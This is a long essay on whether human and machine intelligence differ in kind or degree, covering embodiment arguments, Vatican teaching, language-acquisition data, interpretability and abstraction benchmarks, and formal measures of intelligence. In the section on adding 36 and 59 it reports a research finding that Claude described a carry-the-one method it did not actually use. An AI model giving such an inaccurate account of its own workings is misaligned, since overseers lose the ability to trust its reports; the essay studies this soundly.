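Language models are a better test than chess programs of whether a machine can judge what is relevant, because the rules of chess never change. Language models rarely confuse the two meanings of "hot", and one that reads about the horse's allergy and a track lined with goldenrod will usually connect them. In 2001 Brey listed things no program could yet do, including understanding ordinary language well, answering open-ended questions about a text, interpreting images, finding a way through a messy environment and solving creative problems. Programs now routinely do the first three and have also proved famous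 conjectures. Driverless taxis cope with city traffic, although household robots are much less dependable.

Dreyfus had considered neural networks and preferred them to rules. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, by Dreyfus and Dreyfus, describes two opposed visions of the computer that go back to the early 1950s. According to Brey, Dreyfus thought networks would fail at generalising. Someone who has only eaten apples indoors still knows that they are edible outdoors, because she has a human sense of which differences matter. A network would need the same sense, and Dreyfus thought it could acquire it only by growing up with a humanlike body.

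Dreyfus did not foresee how much a network could learn from the writing of people who had grown up with such bodies. His third premise may be true of those people, and may even explain what they write, but a machine can learn the results from their writing. A vet knows that a stone in the hoof matters to a horse without ever having had hooves. Dreyfus might reply that she has had sore feet. That may help her sympathise, but to solve the horse's problem she has to notice the limp, find the stone and remove it.

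Machines can also learn bodily skills. Engineers often don't need to communicate our performance skills to them, which Denning says we cannot do. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich reported that their autonomous drone had won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The team trained its controller by trial and error, mostly in simulation, and did not ask pilots to explain how they fly. The pilots still coped better with the unexpected. For instance, they could often carry on after a crash, which the drone had not learned to do.

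Denning concedes that networks develop tacit knowledge that people cannot read. This seems to undermine the representation problem, because the weights physically encode knowledge that nobody has articulated. His violinist cannot tell a pupil how she plays any more than she can tell a machine, yet the pupil learns by listening, imitating and practising. Denning adds that a robot without a biological body could not grasp how the musician feels. That may be true, but it is a claim about experience. It would bear on intelligence only if the lack of feeling made the robot worse at something, such as choosing how to phrase a melody. Listeners could judge that without knowing who was playing.

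### Brains in vats and robots with bodies

Brey suggests that by calling intelligence embodied, Dreyfus might have meant either that a body is necessary for having intelligence or that it is necessary for developing it.

Brey finds it plausible that skills such as catching a ball require a body, since they may depend on a feedback system that includes muscles, glands and senses as well as the brain. He finds this implausible for abstract thought. People who lose limbs or become paralysed can still reason, and in principle a brain might go on thinking in a laboratory vat.

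Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson objected in 2010 that the vat would have to feed the brain, remove its waste, supply hormones and respond to its outgoing signals, which would make it a substitute body. They may be right about what a brain needs. But if such a vat counts as a body, then a body can consist of pumps, tubes and computers, and engineers could build one for a machine too.

The claim about development has better support. Children's first words are mostly about things they see and do, and they first use numbers to count objects they can handle. Brey suggests that abstract thought might grow out of abilities such as grouping objects and anticipating what a push will do. However, a child may not need to move around much. Alexander von Gontard and colleagues reported in 2002 that children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy, a disease that leaves many of them unable to walk,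 had intelligence in the normal range. These children could see, hear and touch, so the study does not show that a child could develop without any use of a body. Evidence about children also would not settle what machines need, since AlphaZero learned chess without developing as a child does.

If machines lack intelligence because they lack a body, researchers can try to give them one. Rodney Brooks of MIT built insect-like robots in the 1980s that kept checking their sensors instead of consulting a stored map. Dreyfus called this an important advance but complained that the robots responded only to fixed features of their surroundings. Brooks then joined the philosopher Daniel Dennett in a project to build Cog, a humanoid robot that was supposed to speak and coordinate its eyes and hands. The project met none of its goals, according to Dreyfus, and the robot went to a museum. Dreyfus concluded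 that a program would need a detailed model of a body like ours, with our needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, and that nobody had a chance of building one.

That is a prediction about engineering. On Dreyfus's own account, a machine that did have such a model might act intelligently, so he has not identified a difference in kind that engineers could never remove. Chen and colleagues also imagined an alien that communicates only by radio. If we had exchanged proofs and engineering advice with it for years, we would not stop calling it intelligent on learning that it had no hands, or no body at all. Dreyfus could reasonably say that it would still be clumsy at getting around our world as humans do, but that is a much weaker claim than that all intelligence needs a body.

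### Minds and self-maintenance

Unlike an animal, a robot with arms and cameras doesn't have to do anything to stay alive. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) argues that this difference matters for consciousness. He defines biological naturalism as the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them.

Seth starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its incoming signals and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. Many of these predictions are about the inside of the body and serve to control it. For example, when someone stands up, her blood pressure briefly rises so that she doesn't faint. Seth thinks emotions and moods are what such regulation feels like, and that other experiences build on them. The regulation also continues down to single cells, which are "autopoietic", meaning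 that they produce their own parts and maintain their own boundary, unlike a car factory, which makes cars but not itself. Seth concludes that we cannot separate what a living system does from what it is, the way we can separate a computer's software from its hardware.

He uses this against the neuron-replacement thought experiment. The neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels found that some neurons apparently fire to clear metabolic waste. A perfect silicon replacement would therefore need a silicon metabolism, and Seth says the experiment fails at its first step. This is a serious objection to perfect replacement, but imperfect devices might still leave the patient as good at solving problems as before.

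Seth distinguishes intelligence, which he describes as mainly a matter of doing, from consciousness, which he describes as mainly a matter of being. Simulating a rainstorm on a computer makes nothing wet, but a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess, so Seth accepts that a sufficiently accurate simulation of an intelligent process may count as intelligent. He leaves open the possibility that some forms of intelligence depend on living matter in ways that no simulation could capture well enough, and mentions the biologist Michael Levin, who defends it. To make this possibility an argument against machine intelligence, someone would have to name a problem that organisms can solve but computers never could.

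Even the argument about consciousness is contested. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes Seth's approach but objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. According to Noema's *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and James Manyika of Google hold that life is computational. If they are right, something can be both alive and a computer.

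The enactive tradition, which Francisco Varela and Evan Thompson helped to found, makes a claim that bears more directly on intelligence. Its members think that even a bacterium swimming towards sugar has a simple kind of mind. Sugar is just a molecule until there is an organism that has to eat, and then it is food, and good for that organism. This suggests an argument:

1. Intelligence is a capacity to reach goals.
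2. A system has goals of its own only if things can go well or badly for it.
3. Things can go well or badly only for a system that has to maintain itself.
4. Computers do not have to maintain themselves, so they have no goals of their own and no real intelligence.

The third premise is doubtful, but even if it were true, the conclusion would not follow, because the first premise does not specify whose goals they have to be. Two robots might have the same program and tools, but one makes and fits its own spare parts while a technician services the other. If both can repair the same bridges, they are equally good at repairing bridges. The self-repairing robot has solved one extra problem, and perhaps it alone has something at stake, which could affect how we ought to treat it. But something can have a great deal at stake and still be able to solve very few problems, as a bacterium does.

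### Intellect, reason and the whole person

*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, gives a broader account of what machines lack. It says that "intelligence" in AI refers to a system's ability to produce suitable responses, however it produces them, while in people it refers to a faculty of the whole person, including her body, relationships, moral judgement and openness to truth. Its examples of human intelligence include an artisan who can see a form in raw material and a friend who knows the right word to say. The note concludes that AI is a product of human intelligence, not an artificial form of it.

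The note follows Thomas Aquinas in describing two ways human intelligence works. Reason (*ratio*) moves step by step towards a judgement, and intellect (*intellectus*) grasps a truth directly. A student checking a proof uses reason when she goes from line to line, but she also has to see that each line follows from the ones before. If she demanded a further proof of that every time, she would never finish, so all reasoning depends on something other than more reasoning.

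This argument, which resembles Dreyfus's regress of rules, does not depend on religious belief. But it does not exclude machines. A proof checker applies its rules without first proving that it may, and AlphaZero's network evaluates a position without an explicit chain of inference. The Vatican would answer that neither of them grasps a truth. It says that AI can perform tasks but cannot think, except in the sense of calculating, and that a future system that appeared truly intelligent would "still remain functional in nature". If so, nothing a machine did could count against the claim that AI cannot think, and the claim does not predict that machines will fail at any particular problem.

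The Vatican's case combines premises that believers and non-believers can share with others that depend on faith.

| Premise | Does it need faith? | What it implies about machines |
|---|---|---|
| God made people in his image | Yes | People have a dignity that machines lack, whatever machines can do |
| The human soul transcends matter | The Church teaches it, but Aquinas also argued for it without appeal to revelation | A purely physical machine has no human intellect |
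| Reasoning depends on truths that we grasp directly | No | A machine needs a counterpart to intellect |
| Human intelligence develops through bodily experience and relationships | No | Machines acquire their abilities differently, which may or may not limit them |
| A person's worth does not depend on her abilities | No, though the Vatican bases it on God's image | Abler machines would not make people worth less |

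In 1992 the philosopher James Ross published what may be the strongest argument for the soul that does not rely on faith. A calculator that has only ever handled numbers below a trillion might be adding, or it might be following a rule that agrees with addition below a trillion and gives 5 for anything larger. Ross held that no physical fact about the calculator could settle which. He thought that a person who adds, however, definitely means addition, and concluded that her thought is not a purely physical process. The example came from Saul Kripke, who had used it to raise the same doubt about people, since a person has also done only a limited number of sums. Even if Ross is right about the calculator, it still gives correct answers to everyday sums.

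Turing argued in 1950 that even if thinking requires a soul, an omnipotent God could give one to a machine. Engineers who built such machines, he said, would be usurping God's power no more than parents do when they have children. A Catholic can reply that the soul is by nature the form of a living human body. On either view, tests of a machine's performance would not reveal whether it had a soul.

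Catholic tradition also includes intelligent beings without bodies. Aquinas held that angels are such beings and that they understand more perfectly than people do. The note says that the human spirit does not exercise its "normal mode of knowledge" without the body, but that is a claim about human beings. The Church therefore cannot consistently require a body for all intelligence, and would need another reason to deny intelligence to a machine.

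Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). According to The Immanent Frame's *The Pope's love letter to humanity at the dawn of AI*, he holds that human beings are embodied, relational and emotional, and have a conscience, and that nobody can be all this without being vulnerable, failing and eventually dying. On this account, AI could imitate what people produce without being vulnerable, failing or dying as they do.

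A person can accept much of this without believing in God. When a nurse sits up all night with a dying man, her company means more to him because she is tired and may grieve for him afterwards. A machine that said the same words would give up nothing. But if he asks which drug would ease his breathing, the right answer doesn't depend on whether the one giving it is mortal.

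## How people and language models learn, solve problems and fail

A nurse and a language model can recommend the same drug by different steps. Experiments can compare those steps, which belong to Marr's algorithmic level. The narrow version of the implementation view is tenable only if the steps match. Otherwise, its defenders can claim only the broad version, that people and machines solve the same problems in different ways.

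### How many words it takes to learn a language

Children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Meta trained Llama 3.2, a fairly small model from 2024, on about 9 trillion tokens. A token is roughly a word, so the model got about 90,000 times as much language as the child. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) estimates that a person hearing 30,000 words a day would need about 821,000 years to hear that much.

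The ratio overstates how much text a model needs for grammar. Developers use trillions of tokens because they also want the model to do things few thirteen-year-olds can, such as write software and summarise tax law. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained only on transcripts of what young children heard. As the amount of text grew, these models improved acceptably on grammar tests but less well on tests of meaning and world knowledge. The transcripts leave out what a child sees and feels while hearing the words, such as a dog licking her hand when someone says "dog".

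A common reply is that the comparison leaves out most of the human training, because hundreds of millions of years of natural selection shaped the genes that build a child's brain. On this view, pre-training has to provide what people get from both evolution and childhood.

This is partly right, but evolution cannot have supplied the missing text. The genome is far too small to hold trillions of words, and children do not inherit vocabulary. The genome can, however, carry rules for building a brain that learns well, and compact rules achieved a great deal in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think the genome's rules include a universal grammar, which the linguist Noam Chomsky proposed as an inborn guide to what human languages are like. They add that when other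 researchers tried to give a network a similar head start, it still needed almost as much data.

A fixed head start would not explain everything, because children also get better at learning as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports of the words that 1,841 children could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. If every word a child heard counted equally, doubling her age would double the odds that she says a given word. In Frank's data, doubling a child's age multiplied those odds by more than a thousand. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" the day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

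Frank then trained copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. The models' learning did not speed up. Frank suggests that children's learning speeds up because their memory and processing mature and because they use the language they already know to learn more.

Some of the acceleration may come from children's growing ability to pronounce words, since the parents reported which words their children said, not which ones they understood. GPT-2 is also a poor guide to current models, which can use an invented word correctly after reading one definition. But Frank notes that models usually acquire this ability only after training on vastly more words than a child hears. Learning a word this way also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the user has to supply the definition again in the next conversation.

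These results support the view that human and artificial intelligence differ in kind, if that means they learn in different ways. They do not show that the gap is permanent. If intelligence includes learning quickly in new situations, the results are also evidence that models are less intelligent than people.

### Languages that people supposedly cannot learn

Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in The New York Times in 2023 that models are also too unselective, because they learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", while people can learn only languages that fit universal grammar. An impossible language breaks a rule that all human languages seem to follow. For example, no known language puts a verb's ending a fixed number of words after the verb, as English would if people said "She walk to the old stone -s bridge".

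To test the claim, researchers alter every sentence in a body of text in a way like this. They train one copy of a model on the altered text and another on the original, then compare how well each copy predicts new sentences in the language it learned. Julie Kallini and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in 2024 and found that it learned ordinary English more easily than any altered version. Futrell and Mahowald, who took part in that study, conclude in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that models share some human learning biases, such as a preference for languages in which related words are close together.

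Bowers and Mitchell object that only two versions were much harder for GPT-2 to learn than English. One put the words in random order, so there was no order to learn, and the other used a different scrambled order for each sentence length. GPT-2 learned several of the others almost as easily as English. Both descriptions of the results are accurate, so the dispute is partly about whether a small difference is enough.

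Later tests of GPT-2 disagree on whether it learns real languages more easily than altered ones. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, compared nine languages with six altered versions of each. The real language was easier in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In many languages, GPT-2 did slightly better when every sentence was reversed. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, again found ordinary English easier than reversed English, but they trained each model only once. Ziv and colleagues acknowledge that their training settings differed from Kallini's, which might explain the disagreement. If so, the results depend too much on training settings to support a strong conclusion on either side.

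*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer and larger models. It measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts badly. A perplexity of 5 is as bad as guessing among five equally likely tokens. The table shows how much higher perplexity was, in percent, for altered English than for a matching version with normal word order.

| Alteration | GPT-2 (117 million weights) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
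|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| One scrambled order for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Verb marker four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Sentence reversed from a random point | 10% | 7% | 3% |

The gap is much smaller in the larger models, except for random order. This fits what Chomsky and his co-authors wrote better than the GPT-2 results do. But Llama and Qwen had processed trillions of tokens of ordinary text before they processed the altered sentences. They may have learned to convert the new language into the English they had already learned, as a person can learn to read mirror writing. Size alone also mattered less than the table suggests. For the scrambled orders, the gap stayed at about 22% in versions of Qwen2.5 with half a billion to 7 billion weights, and fell only in the largest version.

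The evidence about people is too thin to support the argument. *Language Re-generation* (2026) points out that a well-known 1993 study concerned a single man. He had an extraordinary gift for languages and learned the natural rules of an invented one, but not rules that relied on counting words. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real Italian rules and impossible ones, such as putting "no" after the third word of every sentence. Futrell and Mahowald note that the volunteers learned the impossible rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. However, activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for language, rose as they mastered the real rules but not as they mastered the impossible ones.

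People can therefore learn some impossible rules, but perhaps as puzzles rather than as language. If so, they have specialised machinery for language that current models lack, which supports the kind view's claim about mechanisms. Engineers may be able to give models something similar. *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models* (2026) describes preparatory training that made reversed English harder for a model to learn.

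Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull drew the stronger conclusion that models lack a capacity critical to any intelligence, the capacity to say what could not be the case. That does not follow, because a model that can learn backwards English can still explain why there are no married bachelors. And if intelligence is the capacity to solve varied and new problems, a learner that can cope with more languages is not less intelligent.

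### How one model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, added 36 and 59. They built a more readable stand-in for the model's network, traced which internal features activated which others, and checked the result by suppressing features in the model itself.

They found two routes working in parallel. One combined features for "about 36" and "about 60" to produce a sum of about 92. The other used only the last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activated one for sums ending in 5. The only number close to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together gave the answer. The feature for 6 and 9 also became active in quite different text, such as when the model had to predict the year of a journal volume, so it was not just a memory of this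 sum.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found a related method in three other models (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*). These models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that rises as it turns. A number's height on the helix shows roughly how large it is, and its angle shows its place in a repeating cycle, such as its last digit. The models add by combining rotations, much as turning a clock's hour hand forward nine hours from six o'clock gives three o'clock.

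The models don't add by the schoolbook method. For these models and this task, that refutes the narrow version of the implementation view, at least if the person uses pencil and paper. It doesn't refute the broad version, because the right answer is 95 whichever method is used. A person who adds in her head is a closer match to the models. In 1999 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues taught Russian–English bilinguals some sums in one language and tested them in both. The volunteers were slower in the other language when they had to give exact answers, but not when they only had to estimate, which suggests that people also have separate routes for exact and approximate arithmetic.

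Lindsey and colleagues say their tracing gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The finding also concerns what a model does before it writes anything. A model that writes out its working, as many newer ones do, can write down the carried 1 when adding, as a child does.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude gave this answer because it learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing it.

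People, like language models, can be wrong about how they think. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they chose for the knit or the sheerness, and nearly all denied that position had mattered when the experimenters asked. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. The volunteers noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

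People and the model both made the mistake of giving the explanation that would normally sound right instead of the actual cause. This counts against treating accurate self-knowledge as the mark of human intelligence, which mildly favours the view that human and artificial intelligence differ only in implementation. People are probably more reliable when they describe slow, deliberate steps, since a child who says she carried the 1 on paper usually did.

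### What a match with brain activity measures

Neuroscientists compare language models with brains by giving both the same sentences. For each word, they record thousands of numbers from inside the model and the activity at many points in a listener's brain. They fit a formula that predicts the brain activity as a weighted sum of the model's numbers, then test it on sentences they didn't use to fit it. They score the formula by the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

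In 2025 Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity during about 100 hours of everyday conversation, using electrodes on the brains of four epilepsy patients, and compared it with the workings of Whisper, an OpenAI model that transcribes speech. Whisper's internal representations of sounds best predicted activity in areas for hearing and for moving the mouth, while its representations of words best predicted activity in language areas. In 2024 Greta Tuckute and colleagues used GPT-2 to pick sentences that should increase or reduce activity in the language areas, and brain scans of new volunteers confirmed the predictions.

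Such results show that a model's numbers carry information that brain activity also reflects. This somewhat supports the implementation view, because a system with nothing in common with the brain would be unlikely to predict which sentences activate it most. But the formula that matches the numbers to brain activity can use anything that varies with the sentences. Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues showed in 2024 that an untrained GPT-2, whose weights are random, can predict some brain activity. In one widely used set of scans, sentence length and position in the passage accounted for all of the untrained model's success.

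Even a perfect score would not show that two systems use the same procedure. For example, a bilingual clerk and a translation program might both keep track of who did what to whom in a contract, so a record of one would help to predict the other even if they translated in different ways.

### Right answers from an unintended rule

Mistakes and lucky correct answers can show how a solver approaches a problem in ways that correct answers usually don't. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute and colleagues use puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one, the rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and require only simple ideas such as above and below or inside and outside.

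*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported that GPT-4 did far worse than people on abstract reasoning puzzles. Two years later the best model had caught up. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025), Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell, gave 480 puzzles to three reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering. The team also asked for the rule behind each answer and judged whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. The models in the table received each grid as digits that stood for colours and could also run programs, while the people saw pictures.

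| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | about 7% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 76% | about 27% |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | about 27% |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | about 19% |

In the puzzle about the top and bottom objects, Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted the examples, but the colour numbers are arbitrary, and it gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the colour in the middle. Claude instead looked for the least frequent values and took the second smallest, which happened to be right.

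The figure for people is slightly too low, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. If the unclassified rules split like the rest, people used an unintended or wrong rule about 9% of the time. Nobody has tested people on the version with digits, where they might also notice numerical patterns. The addition study shows that a solver may state a rule it did not use. But in more than 90% of the cases the team checked, the model's answer at least followed from its stated rule.

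The models' accuracy fell sharply when they saw the puzzles as pictures. Even with programs to help, o3 solved only 29% of the puzzles, and the other two models solved less than 7%. But o3 stated the intended rule for 40%, and often failed only at drawing the grid, so its accuracy understated how well it understood the puzzles.

Beger and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a newer model, on two related sets of puzzles called ARC-AGI. They replaced each digit with a symbol such as "!" or "?", without otherwise changing the puzzles. On the first set, the model's accuracy in two runs was 77% and 81% with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. On the harder second set, it fell from about 23% with digits to 17% and 13% with symbols. The team suspects that developers had trained the model on such puzzles, leaving it fitted to the usual digits. Later models may well score higher, but that would not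 show which rules they use.

These results favour the kind view's claim that mechanisms differ, but only in how often they are used. Most of the models' correct answers used the intended rule, and some of the people's did not. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Mitchell now calls AI an "alien intelligence" and recommends studying it with the methods that psychologists use with babies and animals. Mitchell's cautionary example is Clever Hans, a horse from the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. Hans was watching for tiny movements that the questioner made when the taps reached the right number, so he could not answer correctly unless the questioner knew the answer.

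### Predicting what people will choose

In *Centaur* (2024), published in *Nature* in 2025, Binz, Akata and colleagues set out to predict human behaviour, including mistakes. They collected more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychological experiments, rewrote the experiments as text, and trained a version of Llama with 70 billion weights to predict each choice. Their model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices better than the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task, as Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Not Even Wrong*.

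Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Critics reply that prediction does not amount to such a theory, and one of the experiments illustrates why. A player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure on the planet where she lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other. Suppose ship A takes her to ship B's planet and she finds treasure there. If she repeats the choice that led to treasure, she will pick A again, but if she plans, she will switch to B, because B usually goes to that planet. A specialised model specifies both procedures and estimates how much a player relies on each, whereas Centaur can predict her next choice without specifying either.

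Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, gave other language models a description of this task but no special training on it. In some comparisons, these models' fit to people's choices did not differ significantly from Centaur's. Binz and colleagues had also reported that Centaur's internal activity resembled brain scans more closely after it was trained on human choices. But Da Pelo and colleagues found that models without that training could also match brain scans well, so the match is weak evidence that Centaur had learned the procedures people use.

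Orr and colleagues argue that a theory of cognition must rule out some patterns of behavior. Serious theories rule out people remembering long lists better than short ones, or remembering events more easily as the years pass. Centaur would probably learn to predict such data as well as it predicts real human data if trained on it, since it has about 7,000 weights for every choice in its training data. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported in 2025 that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, while people recall about seven.

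Centaur's success at predicting human behaviour does not show whether it uses the same mechanisms as people. A waiter who has served the same man for ten years can predict his order without choosing his own meals the same way. Centaur's recall of 256 digits is more informative, because it shows that Centaur does not share a limit of human memory.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues took the criticism much further. They call existing AI systems "decoys" that look like human minds from outside and distort our picture of our own thinking if we mistake them for the real thing. They support this with a theorem. Suppose a learning method receives examples of what people do in various situations and must produce a program of limited size that behaves as people would, at least somewhat more often than chance. They prove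 that no method can do this efficiently in general, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy objected in the same year that the proof covers arbitrary patterns of behaviour, whereas human behaviour may have a structure that makes it easier to learn. The objection seems right. Finding the shortest route through many towns is also hard in general, yet delivery companies plan good routes every day. The theorem therefore doesn't show that present models must differ from people. The warning about decoys doesn't depend on the theorem, though. Claude, for example, described adding 36 and 59 the way a person would, but it used a different procedure.

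Futrell and Mahowald think we can learn something even from a very different mechanism. They imagine dolphin scientists studying sharks. Dolphins find prey by listening for echoes, while sharks sense electric fields, so the dolphins would learn that a hunter can find fish in dark water without using echoes.

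## Whether intelligence forms a single scale

The claim that people and machines differ in degree of intelligence requires a single quantity that one of them has more of. Defining that quantity means deciding which tasks matter most, just as ranking dolphins and sharks as hunters means deciding which fish and which waters matter most. Researchers have made two well-known attempts to define such a quantity mathematically.

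### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condenses many informal definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with observations and rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if she is right. With fair coins she should always guess one head, but if the coins are biased, an intelligent player would notice and change her guess.

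They then turned the definition into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π (pi) is the agent.
- μ (mu) is an environment.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which never exceeds 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it in some fixed programming language.
- Σ means adding up the results for every environment with bounded rewards that a computer could simulate.
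- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of each environment. Every extra bit of complexity halves that weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. In an intelligence test, the expected next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want agents to do better on average if they expect simple patterns. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of measuring intelligence by the quality of decisions but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

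By this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence, because chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A simple program that records which actions earned rewards in which situations would score higher. Legg and Hutter suspected that human beings might not score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses. Nobody can calculate the exact scores, because no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Veness tried to turn the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

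### Weights that reverse a ranking

Suppose the only three environments are betting on a biased coin, finding the way through a maze and playing a card game. In one programming language, their shortest descriptions take 1, 2 and 3 bits, though real descriptions would be much longer. A second language has a built-in command for the card game but needs more bits to describe the coin.

| Environment | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Weight in first language | Weight in second language |
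|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Maze | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Card game | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

With the first language, A scores 0.45 + 0.075 + 0.025 = 0.55 and B scores 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.50, so A is more intelligent. With the second, A scores about 0.29 and B scores 0.65, so the ranking reverses even though neither agent has changed.

The same thing happens in sport. At the 1984 Olympics, Daley Thompson finished the decathlon one point short of Jürgen Hingsen's world record. Athletics officials introduced new scoring tables the next year, which put Thompson ahead on the same performances.

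Legg and Hutter knew that complexity depends on the language, but pointed out that switching languages changes it by no more than a fixed number of bits. Even a change of ten bits, however, multiplies or divides a weight by about a thousand. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that for any strategy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, some language gives it nearly the highest possible score. Other languages give almost no score to AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had designed to be as intelligent as possible. For example, a language can put nearly all the weight on an environment where AIXI's first move loses all future reward and any other first move wins it.

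Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective", even though Hutter helped invent it. They accept that the languages in their proofs are unnatural, but report that nobody has found a principled way to identify a natural one.

However, the ranking in the table can reverse only because each agent beats the other in at least one environment. If B earned more than A in all three, B would come first whatever the weights. Some rankings therefore hold under any reasonable choice of weights. For example, a current language model ranks above GPT-2 because it is more capable at practically everything either can do.

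### How efficiently a system learns

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, thought that adding up performance was a mistake. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Chollet argues that developers can give a system skill at a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. For example, a program could store a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a good move, then copy the move from the closest match. It might play that game superbly but be useless at any other.

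For each task, his formula is roughly:

skill × difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

Skill is how well the system ends up performing. The difficulty of generalising, on a scale from 0 to 1, is how much a good solution must differ from the simplest one that would have worked in training. Prior knowledge is the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Chollet defines difficulty, prior knowledge and experience by the lengths of programs, as Legg and Hutter define complexity. He multiplies the result for each task by the task's value and averages over a chosen set of tasks.

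Suppose two women who have never played cards take up bridge, and one plays as well after 50 evenings as the other does after 500. By Chollet's measure, the first is more intelligent, at least for bridge. A third woman who has played whist for years might need only 20 evenings. That would not show that she is more intelligent than the first, because whist had already taught her much of what she needed.

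Deep Blue also does badly on this measure, but in its case the reason is that its engineers did the learning. Chollet says a program that merely contains an engineer's solution is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. The same reasoning suggests that researchers should assess the procedure that trains a language model as well as the finished weights, although a model that picks up a new rule from a user's message is also learning. Language models need far more text than children do, which counts heavily against them, though how heavily depends on how much prior knowledge we think evolution gave the child.

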